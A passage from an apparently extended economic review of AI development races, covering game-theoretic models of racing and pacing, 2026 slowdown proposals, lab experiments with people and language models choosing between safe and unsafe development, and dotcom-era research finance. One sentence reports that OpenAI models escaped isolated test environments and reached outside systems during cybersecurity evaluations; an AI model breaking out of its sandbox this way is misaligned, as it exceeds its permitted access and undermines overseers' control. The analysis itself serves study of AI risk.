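Expensive capital therefore makes firms less willing to slow down in this model. This differs from the simple contest, where higher costs reduced everyone's effort, because development is free here. A real increase in interest rates would make chips more expensive and also make investors less concerned about distant dangers, but the model covers only the second effect.

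A boom could have lasting effects. At a constant hazard of 6 percent and a discount rate of 15 percent, pausing would no longer be worth it if easy money and optimism had already led both firms to race past the threshold for about 11 months. Safety would need an equally long pause to catch up, during which existing systems would stay dangerous and profits would stop growing. The firms would therefore keep racing even if the easy money and optimism had disappeared.

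One firm's financial collapse could also end pacing. If a rival can no longer develop anything, the survivor's profit grows at α when it races, and it paces only if the hazard is at least (1 − g)α. At a hazard of 6 percent, two firms could have paced, but a lone survivor races. A larger lead made the leader more careful in the model where it only had to stay ahead, but here every improvement adds to its profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also counted society's losses from a disaster.

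### Hidden capabilities

Pacing also depends on firms noticing when a rival speeds up. In an extension of the model, a firm's new capabilities stay secret until it deploys them after a fixed lag. A firm can race unnoticed during the lag and keep the lead it has built, even if its rival responds as soon as it finds out. At intermediate levels of danger, firms therefore keep pacing only if the lag is short enough.

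In the numerical example with a constant hazard of 5.2 percent, the longest lag that permits pacing is about eight months at a discount rate of 15 percent and about five and a half months at 20 percent. Impatient firms have more reason to cheat because the profit from cheating comes before the rival's response. With a hazard of 6 percent and a discount rate of 15 percent, the firms could tolerate a lag of almost four years, so secrecy matters most when pacing is only slightly better than racing.

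Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models, could shorten the lag by working inside the labs, if firms committed to revealing their internal progress. A funding shock could lengthen the lag if a lab cut back on outside testing or kept a new model secret to avoid alarming investors.

The extension assumes that a system creates no danger before its developer deploys it. Business Standard reported that in 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from isolated test environments and reached outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations, which makes this assumption doubtful. If secret development is dangerous too, a firm that cheats takes on risk before it earns anything from the new capabilities, so cheating becomes less attractive.

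### A contest for commercial leadership

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn more whenever their systems improve. In Gan's racing model of November 2026, by contrast, speed mainly decides which lab wins a fixed prize. Three labs choose what share of their computing power to put into capability research during the takeoff, the period covered by Gan's scenario for safety research. When the labs race, the takeoff lasts 18 months. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent.

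Delay reduces the danger in this model because safety research continues in the meantime. Gan uses "the value of a month" to mean the reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. At the racing speed, it is 8.3 percent. If the labs had a 25 percent chance of getting through the takeoff safely, the extra month would raise it to about 27 percent.

The labs decline this bargain because each has a high hurdle for accepting a delay:

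Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent. If a lab counted all the danger it created and had no prize to win, its hurdle would be r. With three labs, each counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, so the hurdle triples to 0.75 percent. Gan calls this effect the hazard externality.

The contest accounts for the remaining 7.5 points. In the formula, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning. At Gan's value, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The term π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + NB), where Π is the prize, N is the number of labs, and B is what each lab is worth without the prize. Gan sets π at one half, so with three labs the prize is worth three times a single lab's other business.

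### A higher cost of capital and a smaller prize

The table applies several shocks to Gan's baseline. The results for a smaller prize and for two labs come from the paper, and the others follow from its formulas and reported figures.

| Change | Hurdle, % a month | Computing power for research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
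| Annual discount rate rises from 3% to 5.7% | 8.9 | 75% | 16 months | 79% |
| Prize falls by two thirds | 4.5 | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Prize and other business fall by the same percentage | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Other business loses half its value | 10.8 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| One of the three labs closes | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |

In Gan's model, as in Fudenberg and Koh's, a higher discount rate speeds the labs up because they want to reach the prize sooner. This changes the timeline by only about two months. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever happens in financial markets. If expensive capital slowed data centre construction, the takeoff could take longer even though each lab put more of its chips into research.

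A smaller prize slows the race much more, but only if it shrinks relative to the rest of a lab's business. A stock market crash that reduced both by the same percentage would not change the lab's pace. If a crash destroyed a lab's ordinary business but left the value of winning intact, the lab would have less to lose from a disaster and would race as fast as the model allows. This suggests that a slump in everyday AI sales could be more dangerous than lower expectations for the most advanced systems.

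A lab's closure slows the race in Gan's model but could end pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's, because the models differ in what a lab gains from speed. In Gan's model the prize is fixed, so a lab with fewer rivals has less to gain by hurrying. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a firm without an active rival still earns more from every improvement. AI developers probably gain from speed in both ways, so the effect of a bankruptcy would depend on which gain was larger.

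If an investment shock leaves a lab in business but forces it to stop almost all its capability research, we can treat the shock as unilateral restraint. Gan finds that when one of three labs cuts its research to the limit a common rule would set, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, but this drop is only 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs.

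#### How much depends on the assumed numbers

The 18 months and the number of labs, like the 75 percent, come from the worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. Gan also assumes that racing labs use half their computing power for research, then calculates how strong the contest must be to make them do so. The 7.5 points are what remains after subtracting the other two forces, so they are not a measurement of competition in the AI industry.

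A 3 percent annual discount rate is low for investors in AI labs. At 12 percent, discounting and the hazard externality would account for 3 of the 8.3 points, and the contest would have to account for only 5.3. The discount rate also matters more if AI is less dangerous. When Gan refits the model to a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, the value of a month at the racing speed is 1.7 percent. Doubling the discount rate would then raise the hurdle to about 2.5 percent, a far larger proportional increase than in the baseline.

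The contest's contribution to the danger depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count all the danger from its own research, removing the contest closes only 39 percent of the original gap. Neither percentage is the single correct one, because the contest and the labs' failure to count all the danger strengthen each other. With a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, the figures fall to 69 and 20 percent.

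The model fails under some assumptions. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no level of competition in the model reproduces the assumed racing speed. If safety knowledge does not grow with time, delay only lengthens the labs' exposure to danger, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. The case for slowing down therefore depends on someone using the extra months to learn how to make AI safer.

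### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord that *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described as voluntary. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, assign an internal team to check its controls, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the results. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

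Gan finds that the accord would not slow the race, because it sets no speed limit or penalties and each lab would still gain as much from speeding up. Better safety work could still reduce the danger, but if audits made safety research more productive, the labs would respond by racing faster. In the cases Gan calculated with higher productivity, the faster racing cancelled 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain. Gan does not model how well the audits would work.

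The audits could have a larger effect in Fudenberg and Koh's model if they showed each lab how far its rivals had got, but the accord does not require companies to publish the results. Its signatories also might not want to slow down together. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but he has rejected calls for a slowdown, arguing that the United States must stay ahead of China, Business Standard reported.

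A lab under financial pressure would therefore face no legal penalty for dropping a safeguard it had promised. It might still hesitate, because customers or investors could take the broken promise as a sign of more serious problems.

### When fear of being second removes the value of waiting

Both models leave some room for restraint. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a race for AGI may leave none. The paper revises a December 2025 model and builds on the theory of real options, which are rights to invest later. Waiting normally has value because the investor may learn something that prevents an expensive mistake, but a competitor that moves first can take that value away.

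In Tan's model, two players can each deploy AGI at a cost I. It is safe with probability π and then worth V. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. If the player that deploys first takes the whole prize, its expected payoff is

πV − (1 − π)D − I

The player that comes second gets −(1 − π)D. The player that comes first bears the same loss, so it cancels out of the comparison, and coming first is better whenever V is greater than I/π.

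Suppose deployment costs 10, a catastrophe means a loss of 100 for each player, and the chance of safety is one half. Being first is better than being second if AGI is worth more than 20, but deploying has a positive expected payoff only if AGI is worth more than 120. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, because players there deploy a system that they expect to leave them worse off. If the loss were 200, the region would extend from 20 to 220, so a worse catastrophe does not deter anyone in this model.

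However, a financial shock can deter the players from deploying AGI. If expensive capital doubled the cost of deployment from 10 to 20, they would wait until AGI was worth 40. If the cost stayed at 10, a fall in AGI's expected value from 30 to 15 would also stop them. These effects would probably weaken late in the race, when a lab had already paid for most of its chips and research and had little left to spend.

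#### Testing the assumption of shared ruin

A player's loss from a catastrophe cancels when it compares being first with being second, provided it would lose the same amount whoever deploys. The two players' losses can differ; a government might lose more than a company, for example. But both players must be equally likely to cause a catastrophe. Tan relaxes this assumption in a version where each player believes its own system is safer. If a player puts its own chance of safety at 50 percent and its rival's at 40 percent, the numbers above imply that it would deploy AGI at any positive value, because fear of a catastrophe makes it hurry.

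The same formula works in the other direction. A lab that had cut its safety team to save money might put its own chance of safety at 40 percent and its rival's at 50 percent. It would then wait until AGI was worth 50. A funding crisis could make such a lab more cautious about deployment, provided its managers were honest with themselves about the effect of the cuts.

More importantly, Tan assumes that someone will certainly deploy. Tan compares being first with being second but doesn't consider that both players might hold back. If AGI is worth 60 in the example, deploying first has an expected payoff of −30 and coming second −50, while mutual restraint gives both players zero, so a player that expects its rival to wait should wait too. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon similarly found in 2025 that restraint can be stable when the shared danger exceeds the advantage of moving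 first. Tan replies that their model applies before the race begins, whereas a player already in the race should expect its rival to continue.

Whether that reply is right depends on what the players can observe and how they can respond. A disaster also hurts both firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but a high hazard makes them slow down, because a leader reduces the danger by slowing down and its rival can respond by doing the same. A shared disaster is therefore not enough to produce a suicide region. Tan's thresholds also come from comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment, so the model does not calculate how much a player would gain by waiting to learn more.

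Tan proposes two remedies. The first is to make a player that deploys an unsafe system pay a separate penalty. Tan finds that the penalty must be twice each player's loss from the catastrophe to close the suicide region. In the example, that penalty is 200 and would raise the deployment threshold from 20 to 220, the value at which deployment stops being a loss for the two players combined. A smaller penalty would only narrow the region. Tan would have developers post the money in advance, which would be hardest for a lab when capital was scarce. The second remedy is to share the prize. If the second player received a quarter of it, the threshold would double to 40. Existing shareholdings already have a small effect of this kind. A stake like Google's 13.7 percent of Anthropic would raise its owner's threshold to about 23.

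### The 2026 proposals to pace development

In AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, pacing means moderating when AI systems above a specified level of capability are developed, which need not involve a halt. Support for pacing came from within the industry. According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 people signed an open letter asking Washington to back international work on the tools that pacing would require. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Amodei wanted companies to keep training models but take more time to test them and make them safe. He also suggested a "speed limit" on how quickly AI systems improve their successors.

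Amodei's plan had three steps, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Anthropic would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits, with help from governments where necessary. Finally, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states, which Amodei expected to be much harder to reach.

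Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the plan and promised similar access for evaluators. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such access could make pacing easier by revealing secret progress, but it would not change the profit from racing. Elon Musk also backed Amodei, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would lengthen the lag between development and deployment, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

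Amodei's second step addresses the weakness of unilateral restraint in Gan's model. He warned of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", as quoted in Nairametrics' *Anthropic CEO warns AI race is moving faster than humanity can control* (2026). Yet his first step does not limit Anthropic's own speed, so it puts the company at little disadvantage if nobody else slows down.

### Whether slowing down protects incumbents

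Critics suspect that a slowdown would benefit the leading labs at the expense of newcomers. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warned that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs had a related complaint in August 2026, when the White House was discussing rules for the most advanced models with the largest companies and keeping those rules private. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, Amodei acknowledged in his essay that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to suit themselves.

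The leading labs have a financial reason to want a common slowdown. If they overbuild to take business from each other, as in Rungcharoenkitkul's model, an agreement to build less would raise their joint profits even if it made nobody safer. A lab running out of money would have another reason to ask its rivals to wait. Anthropic doesn't fit that description well, since it raised record sums two months after Amodei's call. But a lab could support a slowdown for safety, profit or both, so we can infer little about its motives from its support.

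Whether the rules would protect incumbents depends on how the rules are designed. A limit that applied only above a certain capability level would hold back the leaders first and let followers catch up. The leader also gives up its lead in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy. An equal limit on every lab's research share would instead preserve the leader's head start. Testing requirements with a fixed cost would burden small firms most. If outside evaluation cost $50 million a year, it would take less than a day of Anthropic's revenue but a tenth of a start-up's $500 million budget.

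Agreements between competitors also raise antitrust questions. Gan distinguishes limits on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, and notes that US guidance calls for judging qualifying research ventures and standards by their actual effects on competition. The distinction may be hard to maintain in AI, because a lab that does less research also needs fewer chips and less money from investors. Gan's model does not include prices or customer demand, so it cannot show whether customers would gain or lose from an antitrust exemption.

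## How people and AI models behave when they fall behind in an experimental race

In models of racing and pacing, each competitor works out its best response. Real managers might instead copy a rival or misjudge the odds, and AI labs publish little about how they make such decisions. Experiments can provide some of the missing evidence. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to play rival technology companies and recorded when the players took risks.

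### A race between safe and unsafe development

Participants played online in pairs. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice, progress, earnings and risk. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who went furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

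Unsafe development also earned players 1.4 more points per round, whatever the rival did. Its drawback was the risk of a setback that wiped out all the player's earnings from the race. Only players who won or tied faced this risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent. For example, a player in the 60 percent group who chose unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

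### The predictions that failed

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose safe more often under the 90 percent maximum than under the 60 percent one, and they expected people's taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how often they chose unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both groups, and their taste for risk made no clear difference.

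Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group later, after players did not behave as the model had predicted. This group chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time. The difference from the 60 percent group was statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages, but not in a regression that accounted for players' nationality, age, sex and willingness to take risks. About 69 percent of the 10 percent group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group, so the two groups may have differed in more than the risk they faced.

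### A rival's choices and a player's position

The other findings are exploratory. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after the registered predictions had failed, which makes it more likely that some are due to chance. Their main regressions use 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards.

The clearest pattern was that players chose the unsafe option more often after their rival had done so. The odds of an unsafe choice were then about 1.8 times as high (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). A player who would otherwise have chosen the unsafe option half the time would do so about 65 percent of the time.

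A player's position in the race was less strongly associated with risk-taking than the rival's last choice. When both players had just chosen safe, each step ahead was associated with a 0.296 decrease in the log-odds of choosing unsafe (p = 0.048). A player who would choose unsafe 50 percent of the time when level would therefore do so about 57 percent of the time when one step behind. This result was barely significant at the 5 percent level, and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the regression left out the player's first-round choice. Being two steps behind had about the same association with risk-taking as a single unsafe choice by the rival. An unsafe choice gains only half a step on a safe one, so a player would have to choose safe against an unsafe rival for four rounds to fall that far behind.

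The effect of position also depended on what both players had just done. The table shows sums of coefficients from the regression that includes the first-round choice.

| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of choosing unsafe for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both safe | −26% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −8% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +19% |
| Both unsafe | +23% |

Followers took clearly more risk than leaders only after both players had chosen safe. Both players can have chosen safe in at most about 42 percent of rounds, since participants chose unsafe 58 percent of the time. Players who had just chosen unsafe were more likely to do so again if they were ahead. In a simpler regression that assumes position has the same effect in every situation, leaders chose unsafe slightly more often than followers, but the difference could be due to chance.

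One explanation is that unsafe choices put players ahead, so the leaders include many people who would take risks in any position. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their regressions do not isolate cause and effect. In the type of regression they had preregistered, both the rival's last choice (p = 0.057) and position (p = 0.064) fell just short of statistical significance.

#### Why followers could take risks for free

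The rules gave followers an incentive to take risks that a real AI race might not. A player who was sure to lose gained 1.4 points from every unsafe choice and faced no setback. A player who was sure to win a nine-round race under the 60 percent maximum also gained up to 1.4 points, but lost about 7 points on average from the extra chance of a setback. Followers might therefore have taken more risk because a setback could not hurt them, even if they did not fear falling behind. In a real race, a lab in second place could also cause a disaster.

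When the maximum risk of losing everything was 90 percent, a player could expect more points from losing the race than from winning it. Suppose one player always chooses unsafe, while the other chooses safe once and then copies its rival. The second player stays half a step behind and earns 16.6 points in a race of average length. The winner's expected score is only 11.8 points, because it has a 90 percent chance of losing everything.

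Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players imitate successful strategies. With strong imitation, the model predicts unsafe play 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time under the three maximums, but people's rates differed by only about 8 percentage points. A version with much weaker imitation and more random experimentation fits people's behaviour better, but attributes more of it to chance.

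Fernández Domingos and Han recommend reducing competitive pressure on AI developers. Their results are consistent with that advice, but their experiment did not test it, because every participant faced a rival under the same competitive rules.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues put seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through the same race. Fernández Domingos and Han worked on this study too. Each model played against itself, and the researchers compared 60 records of play per model with those of 340 people.

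Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. The table shows how five of the models responded to the maximum risk. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| Player | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
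|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The Gemini models chose the unsafe option less often as the risk rose, while the two OpenAI models barely changed their choices. Claude Opus 5 changed the most, choosing the unsafe option almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent.

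GPT-5.4-nano chose the unsafe option about as often as people did, but its choices followed a different pattern. The rival's last choice was by far the best predictor of what people did next, whereas it did little to predict what GPT-5.4-nano did. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that clearly shared the human pattern.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead, which fits the idea that followers take more risk. When the prompt described the company's executive as keen on risk, the pattern reversed, and the model chose unsafe 50 percent of the time when last and 63 percent when leading. They suspect this happened because unsafe choices put a player in front, as in the human data. GPT-5.4-nano, without such a description, chose unsafe 84 to 87 percent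 of the time in every position.

The description of the executive in the prompt had a larger effect than position in the race. Changing that description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A government that used language models to simulate how labs would react to a funding shock could therefore get very different answers by changing the model or a sentence in the prompt.

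It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It correctly recalled the rules 97 percent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent.

### Whether followers give up

In experiments on patent races, players choose how much to spend on research but make no choice about safety. These experiments test the discouragement effect, in which followers reduce their effort. David Zizzo's 2002 test of the Harris and Vickers model, described earlier, found little sign of this effect, as leaders outspent followers only when the followers were far behind. Tied players spent more near the finish, as the model predicts, but players generally spent more as they progressed, which could also explain this result.

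Kassab and Xie found more discouragement in 470 races among 94 people. Players raced to 16 points, some with a head start of two or four, and chose an effort of 0, 1 or 2 in each round. In theory, a follower at least two points behind should quit, and the leader should then choose 1. In practice, followers' effort averaged 0.84 in long races and 0.96 in short ones, although these averages include followers only one point behind. Leaders averaged about 1.5. Followers who persisted rarely won, because players who started ahead won about 95 percent of the time.

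Followers also made less effort in the second half of each session than in the first. Experienced managers might therefore give up more readily than people new to the game.

How much followers invest also depends on the profits they can earn after catching up. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, varied how much two players earned when their technology was equally good. When those earnings were lower, players with equal technology spent more on research to get ahead, but followers spent less because catching up was worth less. Followers' spending fell more when the game had an 80 percent chance of ending after each round than when it had a 10 percent chance. If expensive capital makes labs less patient, a price war could discourage followers more than it would in normal times.

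The results of the patent races and the safety race are compatible, because extra effort cost money in the patent races, while the unsafe choice in the safety race was both faster and more profitable. A lab that falls behind might therefore spend less on research and still cut corners on safety, especially if it is short of money.

### What a budget cut might do

None of these experiments cuts a player's budget during a race. The nearest evidence comes from *The effects of conflict budget on the intensity of conflict* (Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam, 2019), in which different groups had different budgets. Three players at a time bid for a prize of 180 tokens, and each player's chance of winning was their share of the total bids. In theory, each player should have bid 40 tokens whatever the budget. The average bid was 46 with a budget of 90, 70 with a budget of 180, and 46 with a budget of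 540.

The poorest group bid less partly because its players could not bid more than 90, while 29 percent of bids in the middle group were above that. Baik and colleagues think the richest players bid less because winning mattered less to them. Consistent with this, players with a budget of 180 also bid less when they received a fixed payment that they could not use in the contest. A funding cut that affects all labs might therefore intensify competition between very rich labs but reduce it between labs that were already short of money. But every player in a group had the same budget throughout, so the experiment does not show how people react to losing money or to a rival's loss.

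The safety race suggests that rivals would respond more to what a lab did after losing money than to the loss itself. If a leading lab cut its safety testing, rivals that noticed might do the same. But labs see much less of each other's safety work than the players did, so this reaction could be weaker or depend on rumours.

#### The missing experiment

A direct test could give one randomly chosen player a small head start, then give each player 10 tokens a round to divide between speed, safety and savings. Speed tokens would move the player forward, safety tokens would reduce the chance of a setback, and savings would add to the player's pay. A setback would hurt both players, so followers would also have something to lose by taking risks.

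In a round that the players could not predict, the experimenters would halve the tokens of the leader, the follower, both or neither, and show both players the change. Because chance would decide who lost tokens, later differences between the groups would show the effect of the cut. The experiment in *Innovation races* had similar timing, disturbing two competing firms' search for better products in a random period.

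The table gives the predictions for a moderate cut to one player. "Fixed budgets" refers to the earlier example in which two firms split their money between speed and safety.

| Theory | If the leader loses money | If the follower loses money |
|---|---|---|
| Simple contest | Follower spends more on speed | Leader spends less on speed |
| Fixed budgets | Leader spends less on safety, follower more | Follower spends less on safety, leader more |
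| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Leader is less careful | Leader is more careful |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | A follower that had quit may return if it could now take the lead | Follower is more likely to quit |
| Copying, as in Fernández Domingos and Han | Follower takes more risk if it sees the leader do so | Leader takes more risk if it sees the follower do so |

The simple contest and the fixed-budget version predict different behavior from a follower when the leader loses money. A weaker leader gives the follower more reason to hurry in the simple contest, but more to lose from a disaster when budgets are fixed. Letting players save tokens would help show which motive is stronger.

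If both players lost money, the contest predicts that both would slow down, and the fixed-budget example predicts that they would also spend less on safety.

Further versions of the experiment could test other theories. Grossman and Shapiro's model implies that a follower would slow down slightly if the leader's trouble were temporary but speed up if it were permanent, so testing it would require some cuts that last only a few rounds. A rule that eliminated players after poor results would test Bolton and Scharfstein's theory, in which a rival attacks a weakened firm to cut off its funding. Testing Fudenberg and Koh's model would require a safety threshold that rises during the race.

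The experiment would have to be large. If it measured one player in each pair, and players varied as much as they did in the safety race, it would need about 135 pairs per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an 8-point change in behaviour. The four basic conditions would need about 1,080 people, more than three times as many as completed Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. Participants would also have far less at stake than a manager who could lose a company or a government that feared falling behind another state.

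## What firms have done after funding booms and busts

Economists study how funding affects firms' research by looking at booms and busts that changed how easily firms could raise money, because they can't run the experiments they would need. *Financing R&D and Innovation* (Hall and Lerner, 2009) describes one such experiment: give firms unexpected cash and see whether they spend it on research or pass it on to shareholders. Nobody has run the more complex version, which would cut a firm's research budget at random to see how its rivals respond. The best-studied boom and bust is the rise and fall of American technology shares around 2000.

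### Research spending in the dotcom boom and bust

Research is hard to finance with loans, because a half-finished idea is poor collateral. Firms pay for it mainly from profits or by selling shares, and young firms often have no profits. A stock market boom should therefore raise research spending at young firms more than at old ones.

*Financing Innovation and Growth* (Brown, Fazzari and Petersen, 2009) found that cash flow and share sales had significant effects on research at young American high-tech firms but not at mature ones. The effects were large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the research boom of the 1990s. According to Hall and Lerner, the study covers 1990 to 2004, and its seven industries, which include computers, drugs and software, accounted for almost all of the rise in research spending.

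Two of the three economists looked more closely at the bust in an earlier paper, *Public Entrants, Public Equity Finance and Creative Destruction in the High-Tech Sector* (Brown and Petersen, 2007). It compares firms that went public in 1970 or later (entrants) with firms that went public before 1970 (incumbents). The entrants sold $8.5 billion of new shares in 1998, $45.3 billion in 2000 and $7.9 billion in 2002. The table shows average research spending as a share of a firm's assets.

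| Firms | 1998 | 2000 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 22.9% | 34.8% | 20.4% |
| Incumbents | 9.5% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

A firm with a promising project may both sell shares and do more research, so the two can rise together even if easy money has no effect on research. To reduce this problem, Brown and Petersen predicted firms' share sales from their finances three and four years earlier and allowed for industry-wide changes in each year. They estimate that each extra dollar from share sales raised an entrant's research spending by about 15 cents in the same year. Entrants' average share sales fell from 112 percent of their assets in 2000 to 16 percent in 2002, which implies that research spending fell by about 14 percentage points relative to assets, close to the actual drop of 14.4 points.

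The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimate uses data from those same years. Hall and Lerner also warn that research may follow finance because firms are responding to news about future demand, which share prices also reflect, rather than to the funding itself. But the incumbents' steady spending is evidence against that explanation here, since a collapse in demand for new technology should have affected them too.

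An established company can gain from a young competitor's funding trouble without doing any more research, either by surviving it or by buying the competitor. Incumbents spent the same share of their assets on research in 2002 as in 2000, whereas in the simple contest a firm that is ahead eases off when its competitors' costs rise. In five of the six industries that Brown and Petersen studied, entrants had taken almost 48 percent of sales by 2000, leaving incumbents with less than 39 percent. After the bust, incumbents stopped losing market share, and by 2004 they had regained some, mostly because Hewlett-Packard bought Compaq, one of the most successful entrants.

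OpenAI and Anthropic resemble the entrants, while Google and Microsoft resemble the incumbents. The comparison is imperfect because AI labs sign long-term computing contracts, whereas a typical entrant in 2000 had few such commitments and could cut its research quickly.

### Recessions and credit

A firm with enough money may do more research in a recession, because its engineers have more time for new projects when orders are scarce. *Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment evidence from France* (Berman, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) followed 13,000 French firms from 1994 to 2004. Firms without credit constraints invested more in research in bad times, while firms with tight constraints invested less.

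The second pattern appeared only in industries that depended heavily on outside finance or had few physical assets to use as collateral. At the more constrained firms, research fell sharply in recessions but did not rise proportionally in upturns.

A common shock can therefore have opposite effects on two competitors. Suppose two labs each spend 100 on research, and a slump leads the richer one to raise its spending to 105 but forces the poorer one to cut to 70. If the poorer lab recovers only half of what it lost, it will still be well behind after investors return. This matters in the race models because a temporary fall in funding would then permanently change the follower's position.

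### What investors fund in a boom

Easy money also changes which firms exist. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, studied 12,285 American start-ups that received their first venture capital between 1985 and 2004, and followed them until the end of 2010. The chance of bankruptcy rose from 20 percent for start-ups first funded in a quarter with little funding activity (the 25th percentile) to 35 percent for those first funded in a busy quarter (the 75th).

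Among start-ups that later went public, those funded in busy quarters had more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. The same move from a quiet to a busy quarter added about $54 million to a company's value when it went public, compared with an average value of roughly $300 million. Carelessness alone should have made the successes worse, so investors in a boom seem to fund riskier ideas, with more failures and larger successes.

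Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found a similar pattern when they compared the same investor's deals in busy and quiet quarters, so a change in who invests during good times could be only part of the reason. The pattern was clearest among experienced investors. Less experienced investors also had more failures in busy times, but their successes were no larger.

Funding and risk might also rise together only because new technology attracts money and is itself risky. To separate the effect of money from that of technology, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf predicted start-up funding from the amount raised five to eight quarters earlier by buyout funds, which buy established companies. Pension funds and university endowments often decide how much to put into private investments as a whole, so money for buyout funds tends to rise with money for start-ups. The estimated effect of funding was larger with this method.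 The method works only if buyout fundraising doesn't itself predict a wave of risky inventions two years later. This is plausible, since buyout funds prefer old businesses with steady profits, but nobody can prove it.

In the models where a boom increases the number of competitors, the result implies that the extra AI labs would probably try more unusual methods than the existing ones, and that more of them would fail when money became scarce. Financial risk is different from danger to the public, though, because an unusual lab might be working on a safer kind of system. A bust could end that work as well.

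### How rivals treat a firm in debt

American supermarkets provide some of the best evidence on how competitors respond to a firm's weak finances. In the late 1980s, many chains went through leveraged buyouts, in which investors buy a company largely with borrowed money that the company must repay. Each chain faced different competitors in different cities, so economists could compare markets.

*Capital Structure and Product-Market Competition* (Chevalier, 1995) found that the announcement of a chain's buyout raised the market value of the chain's local rivals. Investors apparently expected the indebted chain to compete less hard. Other chains were also more likely to enter or expand in a city where bought-out chains owned a large share of the existing stores. Their behavior resembles that of the follower in the simple contest, which speeds up when a stronger competitor's costs rise.

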